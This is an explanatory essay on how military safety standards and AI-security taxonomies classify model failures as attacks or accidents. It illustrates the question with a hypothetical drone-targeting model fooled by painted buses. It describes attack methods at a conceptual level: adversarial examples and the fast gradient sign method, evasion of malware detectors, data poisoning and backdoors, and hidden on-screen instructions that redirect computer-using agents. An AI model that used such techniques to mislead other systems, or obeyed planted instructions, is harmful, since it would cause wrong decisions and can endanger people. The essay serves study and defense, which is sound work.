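# Attack or accident? How military and security writing classifies adversarial examples, spoofing and data poisoning

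## What do "accident" and "attack" mean when a military AI system fails?

Militaries use machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns from examples, to recognize vehicles in drone and satellite pictures. Such a program can mistake a civilian truck for a military one. The sun may have been low and put the truck in an odd light. A contractor may have labeled some farm trucks "military" in the pictures the program learned from. Or an enemy may have painted a pattern on the truck's roof to cause the mistake, hoping that somebody would waste a missile or kill a civilian. The program's output is the same in each case, and so is the result if a commander acts on it.

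Most people would call the low sun and the careless contractor accidents, and the painted roof an attack. An accident here is a harmful outcome that nobody intended. An attack is a deliberate act by an adversary, meant to make a system fail or misbehave. Security reports, government directives and research plans differ on where the boundary lies, so two offices may classify the same failure differently.

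### How a model learns, and how an enemy can mislead it

The program that recognizes trucks is a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divide its life into a training stage and a deployment stage. In training, developers supply pictures with the right answers attached. Write x_i for a picture, y_i for its label and θ for all the settings together. The training program then searches for the θ that makes the average error over n pictures,

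(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

as small as possible. Here f_θ(x_i) is the model's answer, and ℓ, the loss function, measures how far that answer is from the label. No definition of a truck enters anywhere. The model ends up with whatever regularities in the pixels happened to bring the error down, and some of them may have little to do with trucks. In deployment the settings normally stay fixed, and the model sorts new pictures that nobody has labeled.

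An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a model makes a mistake. In one well-known case, small changes to the image of a stop sign led a vision model to classify it as a speed limit sign. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error. Anyone who knows those parameters can find adversarial changes by holding them fixed and adjusting the image to increase the error. In their glossary, Vassilev and colleagues define the term by the altered input and the mistake it causes, and do not mention an attacker.

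Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An enemy who knows that a contractor collects truck photographs from public websites could upload photographs of farm trucks captioned as army trucks. The same glossary's definition of poisoning does require an adversary who controls part of the training data. By that definition, a contractor who mislabels the same trucks out of boredom has not poisoned the data, even if the resulting model is identical.

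Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. A satellite-navigation receiver computes its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. A transmitter on the ground that imitates those signals at higher power can make the receiver compute a position miles from the true one. Spoofing is older than modern machine learning and works on equipment that doesn't use it, but it can also affect how recognition software classifies the truck. If the software takes location into account, and the receiver places the drone over an army depot when the drone is over a village, the software may classify an ordinary picture of a farm truck as military.

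### Safety and security

Engineers have long distinguished safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns intended harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, apply this distinction to AI. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as its resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. For a self-driving car, their safety example is a sudden downpour that confuses the car's perception, and their security example is a hacker who spoofs its GPS signal.

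Lin and colleagues use an analogy from communications to explain why the two need different tools. Alice sends Bob a message m over a noisy line. She adds a checksum, a short number that a public recipe produces from the message, and Bob runs the same recipe on whatever arrives. Lin and colleagues use a standard recipe called a cyclic redundancy check, but the idea can be shown with a cruder one that adds the digits and keeps the last digit of the sum. For the message 4 7 1, the sum is 12, so the checksum is 2. If noise turns the 7 into a 9, Bob receives 4 9 1 with a checksum of 2, computes 4, and knows something went wrong.

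Now suppose that an adversary, Eve, makes the same change on purpose. She knows the recipe too, so she also replaces the 2 with a 4, and Bob notices nothing. To detect the change, Alice and Bob need a message authentication code, MAC(m, k), whose recipe also takes a secret key k that only they hold. Eve can still change the digits, but she cannot produce the matching code without the key. The corrupted message is 4 9 1 in both cases, but Eve, unlike noise, adapts to the defense.

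The analogy makes the military problem look easier than it is. A keyed code detects both noise and Eve's tampering, so Alice loses almost nothing by preparing for an attack. By contrast, Lin and colleagues warn that aggressive adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples, may reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. A keyed code also cannot detect an enemy who changes how a truck looks, because the camera records the scene accurately and no one tampers with the message. Vassilev and colleagues add that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proof, meaning a proof that would hold however much computing power an attacker had. Many defenses are used simply because they appear to work.

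Safety and security are also hard to separate once a system fails. If an attacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it, Lin and colleagues count the event as both a security breach and a safety failure. They also note that usage is not settled. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, a survey for governments, treats malicious use of AI as part of safety, for example.

### Mishaps and accidents, as two communities define them

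The US military's standard for safety engineering is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers usually cite as MIL-STD-882E. It calls an accident a "mishap", which it defines as "an event or series of events resulting in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness", or in damage to equipment, property or the environment. The US Air Force's *Mishap Investigation Process*, a page for the general public, more plainly defines a mishap as any unintended occurrence with such results, from an aircraft crash to a sprained ankle.

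Neither wording specifies whose intention matters. A commander who fires on the truck meant to hit a military vehicle, so the driver's death is unintentional on the commander's part and the event is a mishap. But whoever painted the roof may have intended that death. In the same standard, the Department of Defense defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage, and a causal factor as one or several mechanisms that trigger a hazard. Neither definition mentions intent, so an engineer who read them literally could log an enemy's paint as a causal factor.

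The definition of a hazard, however, refers to conditions that could lead to an "unplanned" event. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing on the standard's vocabulary, explained that the drafters added that word to stress that mishaps are typically not planned. The drafters still included environmental damage from planned events in the definition of a mishap, so that environmental staff could use the same method, but they added nothing comparable about enemy action.

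The omission matters because the standard rates risk by combining the severity of a possible mishap with its probability. A mishap that could kill someone is "catastrophic", the top severity category. If it is also "improbable", which generally means odds below one in a million, the standard's matrix rates the risk as medium. If it is likely to happen at some point in the life of the equipment, the rating is high. This method works when the cause of a failure is something like unusual light. But suppose the model misreads certain markings that only one truck in several million would carry by chance. The failure is improbable until an enemy discovers those markings and paints them on its trucks. Its frequency then depends on what the enemy chooses to do, and past frequencies are little guide to that.

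The standard is still in force in amended form. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, listed the Department's September 2023 changes. The main addition was a definition of civilian harm, which covers civilian deaths and injuries, and damage to civilian objects, resulting from military operations during hostilities. The list includes no change to the definition of a mishap. The definition of civilian harm has no test of intent, so it covers the strike on the truck whether the cause was sunlight or sabotage. Two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a full revision was still awaiting a decision. A U.S. Air Force supplement of May 2026 still applies the amended 2012 text.

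In machine-learning research, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from poor design of an AI system. More loosely, it describes an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind, but the system built and deployed for it produced harmful and unexpected results. Unlike the military definition, which applies whatever the cause, this one attributes accidents to the system's developers.

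*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorts accidents by where in the development process things went wrong. The designer may have specified the wrong objective, the objective may be right but impractical to check often, or the objective may be fine but the training data poor or the model too simple for the job. The third category includes distributional shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it encounters in use. For example, a speech recognizer trained on clean recordings performs very poorly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its wrong answers. The truck in low sun is the same kind of case. The paper argues that a model should be robust to such shifts, meaning that it should often perform well on the unfamiliar data and should recognize when it is performing badly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the original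 paper's problems with failures in real deployments.

Amodei and colleagues treat security as separate from accidents. Near the end of the paper, they list it among several related topics and describe it as the question of what a malicious adversary can do to a machine-learning system. A footnote distinguishes security, which covers attacks on a legitimate system, such as a criminal fooling a face recognizer, from abuse, which covers attacks by a system that the criminal controls. They concede that many of these topics are close to accidents or overlap with them. For example, a training set in which an enemy has planted false labels is also a poorly curated training set, which they list as a source of accidents.

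### Intent, mechanism and effect

These definitions rely on three ways to classify a failure. The first is by intent, meaning whether somebody meant to cause it. The second is by mechanism, meaning what went wrong inside the system, regardless of who or what triggered it. The third is by effect, meaning what the system did or stopped doing, whatever the cause. Six histories of the same truck show how these classifications can group failures differently.

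| What went wrong inside the system | Nobody meant it | An enemy meant it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread an unusual picture | Low sun changes the truck's appearance | A painted pattern changes it |
| The model had learned from wrong labels | A contractor labels carelessly | An enemy plants mislabeled pictures |
| The navigation receiver gave a false position | Satellite signals bounce off a cliff | A transmitter imitates the satellites |

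Classifying by intent follows the columns and groups the painted roof with the planted pictures and the false transmitter. Classifying by mechanism follows the rows and groups the painted roof with the low sun. Classifying by effect puts all six cases in one group, because in each the system identified a civilian truck as military.

Lin and colleagues sort failures by intent, as do most published taxonomies of attacks on AI. Amodei and colleagues first use intent to exclude failures caused by enemies, then sort the rest by mechanism. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons defines a failure by its effect and lists enemy action among the possible causes. The table's rows are also debatable, because a mechanism can be described broadly or in detail. Low sun and a painted pattern both produce a picture that the model misreads, but a specialist might object that the pattern exploits a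 weakness that no natural scene would ever trigger.

Investigators also learn the effect, the mechanism and the intent at different times. They know the effect as soon as someone identifies the truck. They may be able to reconstruct the mechanism if they have the picture, the model and the training data. They can establish intent only by finding out who painted the roof and why, and the people who know may be on the other side of the front. An office that files failures by intent may have to guess or leave the incident unclassified for months.

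## How do the main reports classify deliberate manipulation?

Some published classifications avoid that wait by ignoring intent, so they count certain attacks as accidents. Arnold and Toner (2021) describe such an attack in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They imagine a US Air Force program called Elendil that identifies enemy vehicles in drone footage. Insurgents steal its source code from a contractor's server and use it to design graphics that the program will reliably read as "enemy" or "non-enemy". They paint the non-enemy graphics on the roofs of their own vehicles and the enemy graphics on several school buses. The next morning the buses set off alerts, and Air Force analysts hastily order strikes that kill 140 schoolchildren, while the insurgent leader's convoy escapes undetected.

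### An attack among the accidents

Earlier in the brief, Arnold and Toner exclude intentional misuse of AI from their subject, which is unintended disasters. Their examples of misuse are an adversary attacking with drone swarms and authoritarian governments using algorithms to discriminate by race or ideology. In both cases, people do harm with their own AI systems. The insurgents trick someone else's system, so a narrow reading of the exclusion does not cover them. Amodei and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction in 2016, between abuse and security, but they treated both as separate from accidents.

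Arnold and Toner sort accidents into three types. In a robustness failure, abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. In one of their assurance scenarios, dispatchers watch software send ambulances to a few overwhelmed hospitals and do not step in. That scenario draws partly on Paul Scharre's 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security about the operational risks of autonomous weapons. All three definitions describe what went wrong in the system or its supervision, but not who caused it.

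The insurgents' attack appears under robustness, after five scenarios that involve no enemy. A skin-cancer app works poorly on dark skin because its developers trained it mainly on data from northern Europe. A missile-defense system mistakes an unusual glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches. An engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a live feed, causing a power company's software to shut down several plants. A windstorm disrupts the sensors at a chemical factory, and the control software keeps reading "safe". In the scenario closest to the insurgents' attack, a company programs its driverless taxis to brake when they detect a face near the windshield. City buses then carry advertisements for a Bruce Springsteen tour, the taxis mistake his printed face for a pedestrian's, and their sudden stops cause thousands of collisions.

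Arnold and Toner introduce the insurgents by remarking that bad actors can exploit the same sensitivity to data. They also do the reverse, turning an attack into an accident. In one specification scenario, managers tell factory software to minimize unplanned outages on a packaging line. The software overheats and destroys the machines that supply the line, because a line that never starts cannot have an outage. In an endnote, Arnold and Toner cite a news report about a cyberattack that damaged a German steel mill as one inspiration for the scenario.

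This classification suits the brief's proposal for a shared collection of accident reports, because an investigator could record the bus strike as a robustness failure before anyone knew who had painted the buses, and engineers could start looking for a fix. But the record would leave out the stolen source code, which no test of Elendil's accuracy would reveal. Arnold and Toner also list five conditions that make severe accidents more likely: competitive pressure, complexity, speeds too high for human intervention, untrained or distracted users, and many copies of the same model. They do not list the presence of an enemy, although it did more than any of the five to cause the bus strike.

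### DeepMind's test for robustness

Arnold and Toner credit their three types to Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Ortega and Maini's 2018 blog post, *Building safe artificial intelligence*, names specification, robustness and assurance in its subtitle. Ortega had also co-written a 2017 paper that gave an exact test for telling robustness problems from specification problems.

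*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes small simulated worlds laid out like chessboards. An agent, here a program that learns by trial and error, moves around the board and collects a reward R. A second score, R\*, which the agent cannot observe, measures what the researchers actually want. The paper classifies a problem as one of robustness if R and R\* are identical and as one of specification if they differ.

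In one of these worlds, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and a box stands in its way. R\* subtracts a further 10 points if the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it can no longer move it. Suppose the short route takes 6 steps and pushes the box into the corner, while a longer route takes 8 steps and does not. Then the scores are:

- short route: R = 50 − 6 = 44, and R\* = 44 − 10 = 34
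- long route: R = 50 − 8 = 42, and R\* = 42

An agent that maximizes R takes the short route, although the researchers would have preferred the long one. The agent did what it was rewarded for, so the fault is in the reward.

In another of the worlds, two agents learned to reach a goal without touching lava. When the researchers moved the lava slightly, the agents no longer avoided it. The agents failed even though the reward was right, so the problem is one of robustness. It would be the same kind of problem if an enemy had moved the lava, because the comparison between R and R\* does not depend on who moved it. Leike and colleagues accordingly list robustness to adversaries next to distributional shift. They treat intentions as part of the environment, and ask how an agent can detect and adapt to friendly and hostile ones.

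If Elendil's loss function takes the place of R, the same reasoning classifies the painted bus as a robustness problem. The Air Force wanted a program that finds enemy vehicles and trained it to do that, but the program failed on an input its training had not prepared it for. In its *Key Concepts in AI Safety* series, CSET uses the three DeepMind categories to organize a field it describes as the search for causes of "unintended behavior". A companion CSET brief presents adversarial examples as part of that field.

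### The same weakness as a cybersecurity problem

Seven months before *AI Accidents*, CSET had also published *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer that describes these weaknesses as openings for cyberattacks. *Hacking AI* borrows three categories from computer security: attacks on confidentiality, which extract secrets; attacks on availability, which slow or stop a system; and attacks on integrity, which cause errors. The most popular integrity attacks are data poisoning and evasion. In evasion, an attacker feeds carefully crafted inputs to a finished model. According to Lohn, these inputs exploit imperfections in how training tuned the model's parameters, and even the best-trained models have a seemingly infinite supply of such imperfections.

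Lohn demonstrated evasion on a photograph of Healy Hall, a Georgetown building with towers. A common image-recognition model classified it as a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. The attack program then looked for a set of pixel changes δ that would make the model answer "triceratops", subject to the limit

max |δ_i| ≤ ε,

which means that no pixel i could change by more than a small amount ε. The program repeatedly adjusted the pixels toward the false answer and pulled back any change that exceeded the limit. In the end the model was 99.9 percent sure that it had a picture of a triceratops, though the building looked the same to a human. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second.

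Lohn had an exact copy of the model, and compared this to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against similar drones. The stolen source code serves the same purpose in the bus scenario. But neither evasion nor poisoning requires breaking into the system under attack. Attackers can make an educated guess about the model, steal it from the company that designed it, or alter public data that developers use.

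Unlike the robustness category, a security classification of this kind shows defenders what an enemy needs and how much effort each step takes, but it has no category for a failure without an attacker. Lohn still mentions one, in which Twitter's software for spotting misleading posts about COVID-19 flagged a post that advised readers not to "give oxygen" to the idea that strong AI was approaching. Lohn doesn't suggest that anyone tried to fool the software, but uses the error as evidence that text systems are vulnerable. Lohn's main advice, which would also help with such errors, is that designers should add independent checks because defenses inside the model tend to fail. For example, a laser could detect crossing traffic when the camera misreads a stop sign, whether a vandal or the weather damaged the sign.

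### Sorting by intent

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, catalogs both kinds of failure and divides them by intent. It lists 11 intentional failures, which an active adversary causes to reach their goals, and 6 unintended ones, which it defines as failures in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". That definition describes the overheated factory well, but it is a poor description of a model that misreads a picture because of fog, which the paper also lists as an unintended failure.

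The catalog has two entries for errors like Elendil's. "Adversarial example in the physical domain" is an intentional failure, and the catalog's illustrations include eyewear designed to fool a face-recognition system. "Natural adversarial examples" are unintended failures in which no attacker has altered the input. Researchers find them by hard negative mining, which means searching for examples that a model gets wrong.

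Now suppose the insurgents search the same way. They photograph every bus in the city, run the pictures through their stolen copy of Elendil, and find a bus whose ordinary advertisement makes the program report an enemy vehicle. They then have that bus driven through the combat zone. Siva Kumar and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that a malicious party sends solely to mislead the system, so this bus qualifies. It is also a natural adversarial example, because nobody has altered it. The two entries overlap because one depends on the sender's purpose and the other on whether someone altered the input.

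Siva Kumar and colleagues also considered whether the attacker breaks a technical rule about access or authorization, and found that in 7 of the 11 attacks the attacker does not. Someone who sends a doctored image to a classifier needs no more access than someone who sends an ordinary one. The people who corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, needed only to be users of the platform. The four exceptions are recovering a customer's training data as a malicious supplier, tampering with a model in the supply chain, planting a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a chosen trigger activates), and exploiting a bug in supporting software.

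In conventional computer security, a break-in is often good evidence of an attack. But with the painted bus, and most of the attacks in this catalog, the system can fail without a break-in at the point where it fails, and only the attacker's purpose separates the failure from a mistake.

The catalog also uses the word "integrity" awkwardly. Siva Kumar and colleagues define it as assurance that only authorized parties can modify the machine-learning system, but they classify physical adversarial examples as attacks on integrity, even though painting a bus does not modify the system. Vassilev and colleagues, in their guide for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), avoid this problem by defining an integrity violation as "deliberate interference" that forces a system to perform badly and to make the predictions an adversary wants.

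Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote their catalog partly so that companies could act on it, and Microsoft has done so. Its engineers now prepare a threat model, a statement of what attackers might do, before they deploy a machine-learning system, and its incident responders have a standard process for classifying vulnerabilities. The catalog is less detailed on accidental failures. It notes whether each attack compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, but gives all six unintended failures the same entry, "safety of the system". It also cites Ortega and Maini's post as a framework for unintentional failures, although the robustness category in DeepMind's 2017 paper had included adversaries.

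### A catalog of attacks only

Vassilev and colleagues cover only deliberate attacks. They acknowledge that flaws in design or implementation can cause failures without an adversary, but leave those flaws out. They classify each attack by the stage of the model's life at which it occurs and by the attacker's objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

In these terms, the painted buses are an evasion attack at the deployment stage, and its objective is an integrity violation. The capability the insurgents need is control of the pictures that the finished model receives, which NIST calls testing data. Their knowledge is harder to classify. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or none, and a gray-box attack lies between them. Stolen source code might reveal the architecture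 but not the trained parameters, which would make this a gray-box attack. If the contractor's server also held the finished model and its training data, the attack would be white-box.

A security officer can use this description to decide what to protect. But it covers only part of an engineer's problem, because the catalog excludes the bus with the Springsteen advertisement, even if the bus fools Elendil in exactly the same way. Vassilev and colleagues do not claim that their catalog covers safety. They write that adversarial machine learning is neither a complete solution to any one desirable property of AI systems nor a subset of one, and that the relationship between it and these properties needs more work.

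Software cannot easily tell the painted buses from the ordinary ones either. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Florian Tramèr, who showed that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying robustly, which is itself hard. An engineer who could reliably detect painted buses would therefore be close to building an Elendil that the paint does not fool.

### Enemies and rare events under one heading

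Lohn's limit on pixel changes is typical of research on adversarial examples. The paint on the bus roof would exceed it because anyone can see the paint. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) urged researchers to also study attacks that people can notice. An enemy wants the model to fail and has no general reason to keep the change invisible.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide their research agenda into four headings. Robustness covers withstanding hazards, monitoring covers identifying them, alignment covers steering systems toward human values, and external safety covers the setting in which people use those systems. They place both rare events and adversaries under robustness. One of their rare events resembles the bus advertisement, in that a self-driving car should disregard a stop sign that appears on the side of a bus. They then describe the move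 to adversaries as a turn from "unpredictable accidents to carefully crafted and deceptive threats". Intent therefore separates the two subheadings, but attacks still fall under robustness.

The two topics share a heading partly because the same work might solve both. Where ordinary training minimizes an average error, adversarial training minimizes a worst case, which for a single picture x with label y is

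max ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where the maximum runs over all the changes δ that the developers allow. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a system built to withstand the worst that an enemy can do may also withstand the worst that chance produces. They present this as a possibility, and it has a limit. The maximum covers only the changes that developers thought to include, and neither an enemy nor a printing company has to keep to that list.

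Hendrycks and colleagues place some attacks under robustness, but they discuss backdoors under monitoring. In their example, an adversary trains a face-recognition system to open a door for anyone who wears a certain item of jewelry. Adversaries insert backdoors during training, often through poisoned data. The system then behaves correctly almost all the time, so the task of monitoring is to find the hidden behavior. If insurgents painted buses and also planted pictures in Elendil's training data, the two acts would therefore fall under different headings, although the same people did both for the same reason.

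Conversely, an attack-like process can occur without an attacker. Developers sometimes train one model to maximize a score that another model assigns. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this training rewards the first model for finding errors in the scoring model, much as an attacker finds adversarial examples. They discuss this under alignment and recommend making the scoring model robust to adversaries.

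This arrangement helps researchers choose what to test, because it encourages tests with both painted and printed buses. It would be less useful to an intelligence officer, who needs to know whether an enemy has a copy of the model.

### Sorting by what the failure harms

Microsoft later dropped intent as the main dividing line. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes a catalog for agents, by which Microsoft means generative AI systems that carry out tasks, often with memory and access to other software. The company's red team, which attacks its products to find weaknesses, led the work and presented it as a continuation of the 2019 catalog. Security failures are now those that compromise the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example by allowing an attacker to change the system's goal. Safety failures affect the responsible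 use of AI and often harm users or society, for example when a system gives some users worse service than others without instructions to do so. The catalog also separates failures that are new with agents from older ones, such as bias, that agents make more serious.

Microsoft's summary classifies failures mostly by effect, but it does not give a rule for classifying an event that has both kinds of effect. If somebody corrupted an agent that helped choose targets and children died, the system would have lost its integrity and society would have been harmed.

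Attacks became more prominent when Microsoft revised the catalog in June 2026. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes seven additions, six of which involve an attacker or a compromised component. The seventh is the disclosure of an agent's internal details. A simple question can prompt it, but Microsoft is mainly concerned that it gives attackers what they need for the next step. The addition closest to the painted buses is a visual attack on agents that operate a computer through its screen. An attacker displays content that looks harmless to people but contains instructions for the agent, such as text too small for a human to read.

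The revision emphasizes attacks partly because Microsoft based it on a year of red-team exercises, in which testers try to make a system fail. Such exercises show what an attacker could do, but they are a poor way to measure how often an agent fails when nobody is attacking it. The share of attacks among the additions is therefore weak evidence of the share of failures that attacks cause in use.

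### Three buses, seven classifications

Suppose Elendil misidentifies three school buses as enemy vehicles. Insurgents painted the first. The second carries an ordinary advertisement that happens to cause the same error. The third is plain, but a careless engineer labeled photographs of similar buses "enemy" in Elendil's training data. Arnold and Toner classified the painted bus themselves. Most of the other entries in the table apply published definitions to cases that their authors did not discuss.

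| Classification | Enemy painted the bus | Ordinary advertisement | Engineer mislabeled the training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Toner | Accident: robustness | Accident: robustness | Accident: specification fits best |
| Leike and colleagues | Robustness: adversaries | Robustness: distributional shift | Specification |
| Lohn | Cyberattack: evasion | No category | No category |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Intentional: physical adversarial example | Unintended: natural adversarial example | Unintended, but none of the six types fits |
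| Vassilev and colleagues | Integrity violation: evasion | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Robustness: adversaries | Robustness: rare events | No listed problem fits |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Security, and also safety because people die | Safety | Safety, or security if wrong labels count as lost integrity |

If a military office uses one of these classifications as a checklist, its choice could affect which tests it runs. An office that tested Elendil only against the NIST attacks could approve it without showing it a bus with an advertisement. One that used only the robustness category might try both painted and printed buses but never check who could copy the source code from the contractor's server.

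The mislabeled bus is the case these classifications cover least well. Leike and colleagues' test gives it a clear place, because wrong labels make the training signal differ from what the designers want. Amodei and colleagues would also recognize it, since they count poor training data as a source of accidents. The other classifications either exclude it or fit it only approximately. Ordinary testing may also miss the problem. If the same engineer labeled the test pictures, Elendil's wrong answers will match the wrong labels, and its accuracy will look excellent.

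## Is an adversarial example a weapon or a defect in the model?

Some of these catalogs list the painted school bus as a cyberattack, and others list it as an accident. Research on adversarial examples has been divided in the same way from the start, because two groups discovered them independently, one while studying how criminals get past security software and the other while studying what neural networks had learned.

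### Two discoveries

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates its beginning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam message past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. A linear filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is too high. A spammer can misspell words that raise the total and add innocent words that lower it. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside pictures. When filters could extract this text, spammers covered the pictures with random noise patterns.

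Some researchers hoped that more complicated, nonlinear detectors would resist such tricks. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested one that looked for malicious PDF files, and the most aggressive evasion they could devise got only 0.025 percent of those files past it. Biggio and Roli argue that this evasion was suited to fooling linear detectors and was too simple to fool a nonlinear one.

Šrndić and Laskov then joined a more systematic attempt, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013). The researchers attacked detectors that judged a PDF by how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in it. Removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, so they only added content. At each step they computed the gradient, which shows how much a small change in each keyword count would raise or lower the detector's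 score, and moved in the direction that lowered the score fastest. Five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker who could not see the detector and trained a substitute on just 100 files did only slightly worse. In this work an adversarial example was clearly an attack, since somebody had already put malicious code in the file.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were trying to interpret networks that recognize images, with no enemy in mind. They looked for the smallest change r that would make a network f give a picture x a chosen wrong label l, so that f(x + r) = l. According to Biggio and Roli, the group expected the background or the shape of the object to change. Instead, the changes were almost invisible, and they made a network label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

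Szegedy and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy on handwritten digits to zero with crafted changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable to people, yet accuracy was still 51 percent. Some of the crafted digits also fooled networks trained on entirely different digits. The group called such inputs blind spots and suggested training on them to improve the network.

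The two groups also measured different things. The smallest change that causes an error shows how sensitive a model is, but Biggio and Roli consider it a poor measure of security because an attacker will try to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation and a quick recipe, the fast gradient sign method. For a picture x with the correct label y, the change is

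δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f_θ(x), y)).

Here ∇ₓ ℓ is the gradient of the model's error with respect to the picture. It shows, for each pixel value, whether raising the value slightly would increase or reduce the error. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the error.

A linear model shows why this works. Suppose a truck detector has 1,000 inputs and multiplies each by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1. It adds up the results and reports "military" if the total is above zero. A farm truck scores −0.9, which is safely civilian. An attacker now changes every input by 0.01, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, and together they add

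1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0.

The score becomes +0.1, and the farm truck becomes a military one.

If a coin flip decides the direction of each change instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. The probability that coin flips would raise the score by at least 0.5 is below one in 10⁵⁴. For a model with n inputs, the attacker can move the score √n times as far as coin flips typically do, so the advantage grows with the size of the picture. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, which makes the advantage about 388.

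Somebody can produce at will an error that chance would almost never produce, which is a good reason to call an adversarial example an attack. But the calculation covers only changes that are independent of each other. Low sun brightens thousands of pixels together, and an advertisement on a bus has large areas of one color. Natural changes like these could happen to line up with a model's weights, and the calculation doesn't show how often they will.

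Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the method also works on neural networks, which are not linear. One network misread 89.4 percent of the handwritten digits they altered, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. They argued that designers build networks to behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested this and found that networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The linear model is still useful for understanding how small changes accumulate, but it does not fully explain how deep networks behave.

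### The same errors in ordinary noise

The coin flips in the truck example changed each input by 0.01, as the attack did. Larger random changes do cause errors, and *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) showed that the rate of those errors indicates how close the nearest adversarial example is.

Suppose that random noise with standard deviation s affects every input of a linear model. The inputs that the model gets wrong all lie beyond a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can push a picture across it, and that part also has standard deviation s, however many inputs there are. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its average by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1 percent of the time. So if the model makes errors on 1 percent of noisy copies of a picture, the boundary must be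 at a distance of

d = 2.33 s.

The whole noise vector is much longer, because it has a component for every input. Its typical length is s√n, or about 388 s for a 224 by 224 color picture, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. A person would easily see the noise, but might not see the change that leads to the nearest error.

The truck detector fits this formula. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.12 per input, roughly 12 times the attacker's change, would push the farm truck over the boundary 1 percent of the time. An engineer who measured that error rate could have predicted the adversarial example without considering an attacker.

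Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a larger collection in 1,000 classes. For each test picture, they estimated how much noise would make the network misclassify 1 percent of the noisy copies, then used an attack program to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the linear prediction. In one case, the network classified 0.1 percent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack program found one at 0.189.

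They also applied a theorem that holds for any classifier. If a model misreads 1 percent of the noisy copies of a picture, at least half of those copies lie within 2.33 s of an error. That distance is largest when the model's decision boundary is flat. A defense therefore cannot push errors beyond this limit without also making the model better at reading noisy pictures. The theorem does not cover clean pictures, and the evidence there comes from the experiments.

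Ordinary processing can cause errors too. Ford and colleagues tested a network that classified 57 percent of very noisy photographs correctly, but only 10 percent after standard image compression. It classified one photograph as a space shuttle with 99 percent confidence, then as a submarine after compression. People could hardly see the difference, and nobody had chosen the compression to fool the network.

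### Useful patterns that people do not see

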